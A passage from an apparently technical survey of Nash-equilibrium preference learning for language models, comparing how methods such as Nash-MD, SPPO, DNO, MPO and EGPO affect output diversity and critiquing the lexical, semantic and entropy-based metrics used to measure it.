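π(y)/π(y′) = μ(y)/μ(y′)

If the reference policy produces one of two equally good phrasings 90% of the time and the other 10%, the penalized Nash policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio at every penalty strength τ. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same is true of reward maximization when two responses have equal scores.

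The updates in Nash-MD preserve the ratio too, if training carries them out exactly. Let R be the ratio between the probabilities of two tied responses, with R₀ its value under μ. Munos and colleagues write each update as a weighted average of the current and reference log-probabilities, plus a win-rate term. The win-rate terms of tied responses are equal, so subtracting one update from the other leaves

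log R(next) = (1 − ητ) · log R(now) + ητ · log R₀

Since training starts from μ, R never changes. It also stays constant when τ = 0, but then nothing corrects accidental drift, such as drift from random sampling. With a penalty, each exact update multiplies the drift by 1 − ητ, which shrinks it.

Much of the visible variety in text is between phrasings that judges rate nearly equal. Among these phrasings, neither objective creates variety, and a trained model can only keep the variety the reference policy already had. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change this by raising the rewards of good responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

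Experiments outside preference learning support the idea that variety comes from the reference policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers and compared a KL penalty with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the initial policy scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure. The final score was 0.93 with a strong penalty and 0.56 with replay, while the chance of finding a correct answer in eight attempts was similar, at 83% with the penalty and 80% with replay. On MathIR, the same penalty also gave more diversity than replay (0.10 against 0.04), but its success rate was only 21%, against 82% for replay. So a penalty can preserve variety without game-based training, but it can also stop the model from learning the task. *Benefits and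 Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy.

### What the equilibrium can change at equal KL

Proponents of Nash learning can reply that the objective creates the pressure toward less variety, and the penalty only resists it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument about reward maximization and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. A preference game also changes the objective, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that its equilibrium can be mixed even without the penalty (τ = 0).

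How much this can matter at equal KL depends on μ. The penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ μ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log μ(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The second term is higher when the policy gives more probability to responses that μ produces often. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes lost diversity to the KL penalty because one coefficient controls both terms, and proposes weighting them separately. This is compatible with the view that the penalty keeps variety, since without the penalty nothing in the reward maximizer's objective would favor spreading probability across responses.

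If μ is uniform, the second term is the same for every policy, so two policies with equal KL also have equal entropy. By this measure they are equally varied, even if they favor different responses. Their variety can differ when μ is not uniform.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The reference policy μ produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks A first, B second and C third. With penalty weights of τ = 0.02 for the Nash solution and β ≈ 0.186 for the reward-model solution, both have a KL of about 0.11 from μ.

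| Policy | A | B | C | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| Nash | 43.7% | 15.9% | 40.4% | 62% |
| Reward maximization | 80.5% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 33% |

The Nash policy is more varied than even the reference policy, because C beats the response that μ overproduces. This does not depend on the equal numbers of comparisons. If the reward model's training pairs came from μ, A and C would have equal scores, and two samples from the reward-maximizing policy at the same KL would differ 42% of the time.

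The Nash policy can also be less diverse than reward maximization at the same KL. In the earlier example, five labelers' rankings make y₃ the Condorcet winner but give y₁ the highest reward. Suppose μ produces y₃ 60% of the time and the others 20% each. At τ = 0.05, the Nash policy produces y₃ 92% of the time, and two samples differ only 15% of the time. Reward maximization reaches the same KL at β ≈ 0.36, where it produces y₃ 56% of the time and y₁ 43%, and two samples differ 50% of the time. Reward maximization is more diverse here because it shifts probability to y₁, which was rarer under μ, while the Nash policy concentrates on the already common y₃.

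Reward maximization and the preference game can favor different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Reward maximization mixes the first two responses in that ratio, because this gives the highest average reward. The preference game selects the policy that wins the most comparisons, which always produces the third response and beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

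The strongest theoretical result in favor of Nash learning at equal KL is about the quality of its output. Gölz and colleagues bound the worst-case ratio between the best average utility available within a KL limit and the average utility a method achieves. As people's choices become more sensitive to differences in utility, the bound for Nash learning grows linearly, while RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially. In their example for RLHF, the reference policy splits nearly all its probability between responses a and b, and the KL limit allows nearly all of it to go to either one. A third response, c, dominates the comparison data, which leads the reward model to rank b above a even though a has much higher average utility. RLHF therefore almost always produces b. The Nash policy almost always produces a, because about 73% of people prefer a to b, so its output is better than RLHF's but no more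 varied.

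## Whether the training algorithms reach a mixed policy

Even if every equilibrium of a preference game is mixed, training may not reach one. Most Nash-seeking methods build on the same update rule, and exact versions of this rule spiral away from a mixed equilibrium. The average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, but developers release a single checkpoint. Several methods correct the spiraling in theory, but the versions used to train language models depart from that theory, sometimes so far that no guarantee applies.

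### Why exact updates drift away

The shared rule, which game theorists call multiplicative weights, favors responses that do well against the current policy p:

p_next(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(η · P(y beats p))

With a small enough step size η, the policy moves toward a Condorcet winner if there is one. The outcome is different when the game has an equilibrium p\* that gives some probability to every response. Every response then wins exactly half the time against p\*, so p\* wins exactly half the time against any policy. Two lines show what one update does to the divergence between p\* and the current policy:

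KL(p\* ‖ p_next) − KL(p\* ‖ p) = log Σ p(y) · exp(η(P(y beats p) − ½))

≥ η · Σ p(y) · (P(y beats p) − ½) = 0

The first line follows from the update rule, because the win-rate term averages to zero under p\*. The second follows from Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs) and the fact that p wins half the time against itself. An exact update therefore never brings the policy closer to p\*. The divergence stays the same only if every response has the same win rate against p, in which case p is already an equilibrium.

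The drift occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where each response always beats one of the others and always loses to the third, so the Nash policy gives each a probability of one third. Training starts from 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Against this policy, rock wins 50% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. One update with η = 1 changes the policy to 49.8% rock, 28.2% paper and 22.0% scissors, and its divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.0566 to 0.0605.

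The new policy beats the old one 50.8% of the time. A developer who compared each checkpoint with the one before would see steady improvement while the policy moved away from the equilibrium. The probability of paper rises until scissors becomes the better reply, then the probability of scissors rises until rock becomes the better reply, and the policy keeps cycling around the equilibrium at a growing distance. In this game the divergence grows without limit, so late in training at least one response has almost disappeared.

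The drift is slow when steps are small, since halving η cuts the increase per update to about a quarter. A few rounds with small steps would barely change a policy's diversity through this mechanism, but long training or large steps could remove most of it.

### What convergence on average means

The average that converges is a mixture of policies. To use it, a developer would keep every checkpoint, pick one at random for each request and sample a response from it. Suppose training produced three checkpoints that always answered rock, paper and scissors respectively. Their mixture would be exactly the Nash policy, but a developer who released only one of them would release a model with no per-prompt diversity. A guarantee that the average converges doesn't rule this out.

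Wang and colleagues object to the resources needed to store and run many models. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, in which the final checkpoint itself approaches an equilibrium.

### Nash-MD pulls the policy back

Munos and colleagues change the update in two ways. Nash-MD first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which amounts to a weighted average of their log-probabilities:

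π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

It then applies the multiplicative update to this mixture, using win rates against the mixture rather than against the current policy:

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix))

In the rock-paper-scissors example with a uniform reference policy μ, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, one Nash-MD update gives the policy (0.481, 0.288, 0.231). The divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.0566 to 0.0489 because the pull toward μ is stronger than the outward drift.

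The proof balances the same two forces. If π\* is the equilibrium of the penalized game, each update satisfies

KL(π\* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ π) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ comes from the pull, and 2η² bounds the error from the drift. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last iterate, but that iterate converges to the penalized equilibrium, which depends on μ.

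Playing against the mixture also improves the convergence guarantee, because the Nash-MD bound does not depend on the smallest probability that μ gives to any response. A simpler version that plays against the current policy converges to the same equilibrium, but its known rate does depend on that probability. Language models can produce an enormous number of responses, so the smallest probability is close to zero.

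The bound is still very loose at practical settings. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues selected for their summarization experiment, the bound equals 125,000/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 would take more than a million exact updates. Training may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, is also a different algorithm. It draws one response from the model and one from the mixture, and rewards the model's response according to the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. The weight on μ in the mixture stays fixed, whereas the schedule in the theorem reduces it as 2/(t + 2). Mixing over whole responses would require summing over all possible responses. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* notes that the practical algorithm avoids this by sampling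 one token at a time from an approximate mixture.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization models, with the large language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The Nash-MD-PG model with a weight of 0.125 on μ beat each of the other 13. It won 59% of comparisons with pure self-play (a weight of zero) and 84% with a model trained only against μ (a weight of one). We would expect this of a policy near equilibrium, but 13 opponents are a tiny sample of the possible policies. The comparison also doesn't show whether the winning model mixes its answers.

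### MPO moves the anchor and EGPO looks ahead

The reference policy stabilizes Nash-MD but also shifts the equilibrium. MPO is designed to remove this shift by resetting the reference policy to the solution of each penalized game. In rock-paper-scissors with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) as the first reference and τ = 0.1, the first solution is (0.350, 0.366, 0.284) and the second is (0.320, 0.349, 0.330). The divergence from the unpenalized equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.006 and then to 0.0007.

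Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game. In practice, they can't tell when training has solved each penalized game, so they replace the reference policy and the opponent at fixed intervals. Their experiments used three or four rounds of self-play. Models whose reference was periodically replaced outperformed models whose reference stayed fixed, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation of the theory. But replacing the reference also lets a model move further from its starting point, which could improve performance even if preferences had no cycles.

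MPO could also reduce variety, since better convergence preserves variety only when the equilibrium itself is varied. A fixed penalty keeps some probability on every response μ can produce. Repeated resets remove that guarantee, and if there is a Condorcet winner, MPO converges to a policy that always gives it.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) corrects the drift by taking a trial step and measuring win rates against the resulting policy. It then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates for the real step. In rock-paper-scissors, the trial step is the ordinary update to (0.498, 0.282, 0.220). The real step gives (0.486, 0.288, 0.225), and the divergence falls to 0.0530 even without a penalty.

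With a penalty, EGPO's last iterate converges to the penalized equilibrium at an exponential rate. Zhou and colleagues also prove that it converges to the unpenalized equilibrium, with the number of updates growing roughly as 1/ε for a target error of ε. Noisy win-rate estimates leave an error proportional to σ²/(ητ²), where σ² measures the noise. This error matters most when the penalty is weak, which is also when the penalized equilibrium is closest to the unpenalized one.

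The EGPO paper also criticizes earlier methods for defining each new policy as the exact minimum of a loss. Developers take only a few gradient steps toward that minimum, so errors can accumulate from round to round. EGPO instead uses single gradient steps on an online version of the IPO loss. These steps match the theoretical update when each response has its own adjustable parameter, but a language model shares its parameters across all responses, so its steps still differ from that update.

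The guarantees compare as follows.

| Method | Equilibrium | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalized | Last iterate | About 1/T |
| INPO | Penalized | Last iterate, if training stays near μ | About 1/T |
| MPO | Unpenalized | Last iterate | No rate given |
| EGPO | Penalized | Last iterate | Exponential |
| EGPO | Unpenalized | Last iterate | About 1/T |
| SPPO | Unpenalized | Average | About 1/√T |
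| DNO, in theory | Unpenalized | Average | About 1/√T |
| DNO, in practice | None guaranteed | Neither | None |

Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified the condition for INPO, and that it is not easy to verify or enforce.

### SPPO in theory and in practice

SPPO starts from the multiplicative update and takes its logarithm. Each response's log-ratio, the log of its new probability divided by its old one, should then equal η · P(y beats π) − log Z, where Z is the rescaling constant. Estimating Z is expensive, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 and minimizes the squared error

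( log[π_next(y)/π(y)] − η(P(y beats π) − ½) )²

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so both can lose probability to responses that no judge has seen. SPPO's loss sets a separate target for each response.

The theorem behind SPPO assumes that training fits the update exactly and that η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The average of the T policies then approaches an equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√T. The experiments ran for three rounds, and the paper reports scores for each round's checkpoint rather than for a mixture. With only three rounds, a 1/√T rate guarantees little even about the average.

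The step size is much further from the theory. The experiments set η to 1,000. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons then has a target log-ratio of 100, which corresponds to multiplying its probability by about 10^43. An exact update of this size would turn the rock-paper-scissors policy from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into one that almost always answers paper.

The shortcut for log Z also fails at this scale. Jensen's inequality, applied as in the divergence proof, shows that log Z is at least η/2, with equality only when all responses have the same win rate. With the shortcut, the new probabilities in the rock-paper-scissors example would add up to 1.004 at η = 1, which is harmless, but to more than 10^50 at η = 1,000.

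Training can't reach such targets, because no probability can exceed one. How far the model moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and on when training stops. SPPO used a small learning rate and carried forward the model it had after the first pass over each round's prompts. Any variety that early stopping preserves would come from staying near the starting model rather than from reaching a mixed equilibrium.

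The choice of training data moves SPPO further from the theoretical update. For each prompt, the model produces five responses, and PairRM compares them to estimate their win rates. SPPO then trains only on the responses with the highest and lowest scores. The other three help to estimate the win rates, but the loss does not directly constrain their probabilities.

### DNO becomes iterative DPO

Theoretical DNO approximates the same update by comparing pairs. For responses y₁ and y₂ with win rates r₁ and r₂ against the current policy, it sets a soft target of σ(r₁ − r₂) and adjusts the policy's log-ratios to match. At the end, it returns the uniform mixture of all the policies. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that deploying this mixture is unrealistic.

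They offer a different assurance, that each exact update beats the previous policy at least half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy can meet this condition in every round while moving away from the equilibrium. The practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. If the validation measure is a win rate, this selection does not inherently favor a varied checkpoint over a repetitive one.

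The practical loss also removes a limit set by the game. Because win rates are bounded, the soft target can't exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two log-ratios. Practical DNO replaces this target with DPO's hard label, which treats the preferred response as the certain winner. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the end of training or conflicting data stops the policy from becoming more extreme.

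Rosset and colleagues justify the hard label by scaling up the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large margin. Scaling the rewards and the penalty together leaves the exact update unchanged and brings the soft targets closer to one. Keeping only large-margin pairs is supposed to limit how much scaling is needed.

Practical DNO also poses a problem for the argument about mixed equilibria because it builds its pairs from numerical ratings. Within one set of ratings, there is always a top response or a tie for first place, so the preferences can't form the cycles that would force a Nash policy to mix. Ratings from different rounds could still conflict.

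### An independent test of practical DNO

In 2024, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for their re-implementation, using about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts split across three rounds. In the main runs, the model produced five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rated these and a response it had written itself on a scale from 0 to 6.

Responses that scored at least 5 counted as good, and training usually paired them with responses that scored at least two points lower. When the model's response beat GPT-4o's, a one-point gap was enough. Each round also reused some pairs from earlier rounds.

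GPT-4o also judged the final models' responses to AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts against its own. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average response lengths in characters.

| Model | Annotator | Win rate before | Win rate after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% | 2,237 | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% | 40.1% | 2,237 | 3,185 |
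| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 6.8% | 16.3% | 1,375 | 7,699 |

Practical DNO clearly raised scores under this judge. But GPT-4o was teacher, judge and opponent in the main runs, so part of the gain may reflect its preference for text like its own. Mistral's responses also became more than five times as long, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the length correction works at that length. Each result comes from a single training run.

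Their ablations suggest that the teacher's responses account for much of the gain. Without them, the length-controlled win rate of a separate Llama run fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. The number of responses sampled from the model made little difference, with win rates between 43.9% and 46.0% and no trend from one sample to seven. In theory, more samples should give a better estimate of each response's win rate against the current policy. But the number of training pairs also varied, from about 6,700 to 68,800, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling more responses.

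The teacher supplies only one response per prompt, and in the main runs that response was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. Training on those pairs rewards the model for moving toward a single answer, which could make its outputs less varied. Tsai and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

The DNO paper lists several ways in which practical DNO departs from its theory. A large gap on a rating scale is only a rough substitute for a large gap in win rates. GPT-4o, which served as both judge and teacher, sometimes returned too few ratings or numbered them inconsistently. Its own response always came last, so any bias toward that position would affect that response every time. The model's samples also become outdated as training proceeds within a round, and five samples cover only a small part of what the model can produce.

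None of the experiments evaluated the mixture of checkpoints that the Nash guarantee applies to, or tested how the method handles cyclic preferences. The results are therefore evidence about iterative DPO with filtered pairs and a strong teacher, and they can't show whether seeking an equilibrium preserves output diversity.

Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO on Llama. SPPO finished at 31.3% and online DPO at 29.9%, both slightly below the untrained model's 31.7%. They tuned only the learning rate for these methods and draw no conclusions about either from the runs.

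### Near-identical responses

Errors in the preference model can also push training away from a varied policy. Exact updates preserve the balance between equally good paraphrases only if the preference model scores them as tied. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often gives one of two near-identical responses a large advantage. SPPO then makes a large change in probability because of a trivial difference.

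S-SPPO measures the similarity S of the two responses with a separate text-embedding model and shrinks the preference toward one half:

P_calibrated = ½ + (1 − S) · (P − ½)

If the win rate is 90% and the similarity is 0.95, the calibrated win rate is 52%. At SPPO's step size of 1,000, this lowers the target log-ratio from 400 to 20. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses.

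Chen and colleagues prove that the calibrated preferences still define a constant-sum game. Their convergence result, like SPPO's, applies to the average policy, not the final checkpoint.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, S-SPPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 41.0%, against 38.8% for SPPO. Over three rounds, SPPO's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell 1.2 points, from 31.0 to 29.8, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. SPPO's decline is small, though Chen and colleagues describe it as a severe collapse. Arena-Hard measures judged quality, so the decline does not show that SPPO's answers became more alike.

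According to the paper's impact statement, the method preserves diversity and keeps the model from settling into a narrow set of outputs, but neither the main text nor the appendices include a measurement of how much responses to the same prompt differ. The extra loss term acts on internal representations, and two responses can have different representations but very similar wording or meaning.

The calibration could help or hurt diversity. It should protect the balance between paraphrases by weakening arbitrary preferences. But suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Suppose also that A and B are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9, while C is quite different from both, with a similarity of zero. The original Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third. After calibration, the Nash policy gives A and B 47.6% each and C only 4.8%, which almost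 eliminates the one response that is different.

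## How diversity is measured and where the metrics mislead

A per-prompt diversity score can be based on the words the sampled responses share, on their meanings, or on the model's own probabilities. These scores often disagree, and the word-based metrics are poorly suited to detecting a mixed equilibrium.

### Counting words

Lexical metrics compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a set that are different from one another:

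distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Longer texts tend to score lower, because common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which Kirk and colleagues used to remove this bias, replaces the total with the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

N is the number of different n-grams, C is the total number of n-grams, and V is the vocabulary size. For random draws from 1,000 equally common words, distinct-1 averages 0.95 with 100 draws and 0.63 with 1,000. EAD averages 1 in both cases. Real words are not equally common, so the correction is incomplete. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the EAD formula implies that only about 1% of 1,000 words would be repeats, far fewer than in ordinary English.

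Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. For each response, it calculates

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the other responses, and b is a penalty for being shorter than they are. The average over the set is self-BLEU, and a lower value means more varied wording.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding metrics use a neural network that turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

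1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Entailment metrics use a model that labels two sentences as implying each other, contradicting each other or neither. A common version scores implication as −1, contradiction as +1 and neither as 0, then averages over pairs. Kirk and colleagues gave their model single sentences from each response because these were closer to its training data than whole responses.

A third approach groups responses that make the same point and counts the groups. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, treat two computer programs as equivalent only if they give identical outputs on every test input. For ordinary text, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, ask a judge model whether a user who had seen one response would find the other redundant. They link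 every redundant pair and count the connected groups. A single lenient judgment can merge two groups, because if A is linked to B and B to C, all three count as one response even if A and C differ.

Researchers can also report the chance that two random responses fall into different groups. If the policy produces a response in group k with probability qₖ, this chance is 1 − Σ qₖ².

Kirk and colleagues chose EAD, embedding distance and entailment because an earlier validation study found that all three agree well with human judgments of diversity. Shypula and colleagues note that, in the same study, embedding metrics did worse than people at judging the diversity of human-written content.

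### Policy entropy

Policy entropy, the measure of evenness that appeared earlier as part of the KL penalty, has this formula:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Computing the entropy of a model's responses exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Researchers instead estimate it by averaging −log π(y|x) over sampled responses, or by averaging the entropy of the next-token distribution along each response. Both estimates require access to the model's probabilities.

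Entropy combines variety of ideas with variety of wording. If each response expresses one idea, the total splits exactly:

H(response) = H(idea) + H(wording given the idea)

A fall in entropy does not show how many ideas a model has lost, because entropy also measures variety in wording. Suppose a model chooses evenly among three ideas and has 100 equally likely wordings for each. Its entropy is log 3 + log 100, or about 5.7. Training that leaves one wording per idea removes 81% of this entropy but keeps all three ideas, while training that leaves only one idea, with all its wordings, removes 19%.

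### One idea in three wordings, three ideas in one template

The same split affects word-based metrics. Suppose a user asks how to spend Saturday afternoon, and one model gives these three answers:

- Take a long walk along the river today.
- Why not stroll beside the water for hours?
- A lengthy riverside ramble would suit you nicely.

Another model gives these:

- You could spend the afternoon at the museum.
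- You could spend the afternoon at the beach.
- You could spend the afternoon at the library.

All six sentences have eight words, so length does not affect the comparison. The walking suggestions contain 21 two-word runs, all different, so their distinct-2 is 1. The template answers also contain 21, but only nine distinct ones, so their distinct-2 is 0.43. Self-BLEU computed on single words and two-word runs is zero for the walking suggestions and 0.87 for the template answers. By both metrics the first model is far more varied, even though its answers all make the same suggestion and the second model's answers make three different ones.

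An entailment model would probably rank the two sets correctly, since the walking suggestions roughly imply one another. But it would label the museum and beach suggestions only as unrelated, because recommending one does not contradict recommending the other. Embedding distance would depend on how heavily the network weights the final word relative to the shared template.

Now suppose that judges' preferences among the museum, the beach and the library form a cycle, with each place beating the next by the same margin. The Nash policy then recommends each a third of the time. The table compares 16 samples from this policy with 16 from each of two policies that each recommend only one place.

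| Policy | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Ideas | Pairs with different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the museum, same sentence | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Even mixture of three, same template | 0.08 | Usually 1 | 3 | About 67% |
| Always a walk, no shared two-word runs | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Self-BLEU usually can't distinguish the mixture from the single repeated sentence, because it compares each response with all the others. Once every recommendation has appeared at least twice, each response has an exact copy in the set and scores 1. With 16 samples, this happens about 96% of the time. Distinct-2 rises only from 0.06 for the repeated sentence to 0.08 for the mixture, a smaller change than a little extra paraphrasing would cause.

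Real models vary their wording more than this, but the problem remains. A Nash policy spreads probability across answers that judges tell apart, while word overlap depends mostly on phrasing. Lower self-BLEU after Nash-seeking training could mean that the model gives more answers, or just that it phrases one answer in more ways.

Counting ideas can miss diversity in format. If a judge's preferences form a cycle among a list, an essay and a table with the same content, the equilibrium mixes the three formats. Counting ideas would treat them as one response, while a lexical metric might detect the mixture.

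### Length and truncation

Length can affect a diversity score even when researchers don't mean to change the length. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) found that shorter stories tended to score higher on both entropy and ArmoRM, a reward model. It also tested the selection rule of Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which trains models on pairs in which the preferred response is the more diverse one. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

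Training on these pairs shortened the models' stories, from 123 to 111 words for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74 to 62 for OLMo 2 7B. Deshpande and colleagues then built a second set of pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. Models trained on this set wrote longer stories than before training, at 139 and 84 words, so matching lengths within pairs did not keep output length constant. Deshpande and colleagues suspect this happened because the set had more long pairs than short ones.

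The bias can also favor long text. Deshpande and colleagues also measured the average semantic distance between the words of a story, which tends to be higher for longer stories. To correct for length, they grouped 800,000 stories by word count and gave each new story a rank from 0 to 9 among stories of the same length.

Most of their metrics score variety within a single story, so the size of the length bias may be different for sets of responses. But distinct-n is also biased by length when applied to a set. Nash-seeking and reward-based methods can produce responses of very different lengths, and practical DNO made Mistral's responses more than five times as long. A lower distinct-n for such a model might reflect only its longer responses.

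Cutting every response to the same number of tokens introduces a different error, because openings are more formulaic than the rest of the text. In a pilot sample of 20,000 stories, Deshpande and colleagues found that the most repeated grammatical pattern, which includes openings such as "In a" and "As the", occurred in 15,782 stories. Nearly a quarter of its occurrences were at the very start. A metric computed on the first few dozen tokens would therefore understate diversity. Truncation can also happen by accident, since many embedding models process only the first few hundred tokens. Two long answers that share an introduction but reach opposite conclusions could then have nearly identical embeddings.

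### Number of samples and temperature

Jain and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16, and Shypula and colleagues sampled 32. A metric that divides the number of distinct ideas by the number of responses falls as more responses are sampled. For the even mixture of three recommendations, it averages 0.52 with five responses, 0.19 with 16 and 0.09 with 32, although the policy is the same. Distinct-n falls for the same reason, and self-BLEU tends to rise because each response has more others to overlap with.

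The chance that two responses differ does not have this problem, because it averages two thirds for the even mixture at any sample size. Shypula and colleagues switch to a pairwise measure of this kind when the number of programs varies between models. A larger sample still helps find rare answers. The penalized Nash policy in the earlier example produces its less popular answer about once in 21 samples, so a set of five contains that answer 22% of the time and a set of 16 contains it 54% of the time.

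Temperature (T) flattens or sharpens the model's token probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. If a 70–30 choice between two answers depends on one token, sampling at T = 0.5 turns it into 84–16. Sampling matches the trained policy only at T = 1, and only if no other setting changes the probabilities. Nucleus sampling, a common setting, changes them by discarding the least likely tokens. Jain and colleagues set it to keep the most likely tokens that together hold roughly 90% of the probability, so an answer that depends on a discarded token never appears.

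High temperatures can raise vocabulary diversity without adding many ideas. When Jain and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2 on prompts asking for advice or opinions, vocabulary diversity (the share of two responses' combined vocabulary that appears in only one of them) rose from 0.48 to 0.74. The average number of distinct viewpoints in five responses rose only from 1.08 to 1.24. On factual questions with one correct answer, the number of different answers rose from 1.57 to 2.38, which means more errors.

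### Incoherent text and quality thresholds

Random text scores as highly varied on most of these metrics. Shypula and colleagues asked the base model Llama 2 70B to write stories from prompts. When the prompts included no example stories, the model scored 75 out of 100 for the judged difference between its stories but only 23 for their quality.

Their remedy, which they call effective semantic diversity, counts only responses above a quality threshold:

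effective diversity = (number of distinct valid responses) / (number of responses)

The test used 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned some output on every test input. This is a lenient standard, but checking it requires no human or AI judge.

The threshold reversed the result for models trained with reinforcement learning. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, their embedding diversity was 2.3 standard deviations lower, but their effective diversity was 2.5 standard deviations higher. DPO also lowered embedding diversity, but its effect on effective diversity was small and not statistically significant. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs with one another, those from the reinforcement learning models were again less varied, by 3.1 standard deviations, so these models' higher effective diversity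 came from producing more valid programs.

The paper's pairwise formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, a flaw that matters if others reuse it. Sixteen copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score zero. This flaw can't affect the comparison among valid programs.

For creative writing, where there is no sharp line between valid and invalid, Shypula and colleagues multiply the difference between two stories by the quality of each:

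quality(a) · quality(b) · (1 − similarity(a, b))

GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B and the three stages of Tülu 3, an openly released series of models trained from it. Each figure is an average over three prompt formats.

| Stage | Quality | Lexical diversity | Judged difference | Quality-weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
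| Base model | 49.7 | 97.6 | 65.6 | 15.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.1 | 98.7 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 99.0 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| DPO, then PPO | 90.7 | 99.0 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

From supervised fine-tuning to the final model, lexical diversity rises slightly, judged difference falls by more than half, and quality-weighted difference falls by only 7%. The last drop is small because the formula multiplies by quality twice. Quality rises by a factor of about 1.46, and squaring that gives about 2.1, which offsets most of the fall in judged difference.

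In the paper's summary statistics, quality-weighted difference increases greatly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The raw averages do not show a large increase, and all three Tülu 3 models trained with reinforcement learning score slightly below their supervised versions. Preference-trained models also do not always beat the base model on this measure. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base, averages only 7.5.

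Diversity measured with a quality threshold indicates how many usable alternatives a user would get. It is less suitable as the only test of whether an objective preserves variety, because a model can gain effective diversity just by making fewer mistakes. Reporting both the share of good responses and the variety among them would separate the two effects.

### Different tasks, different kinds of variety

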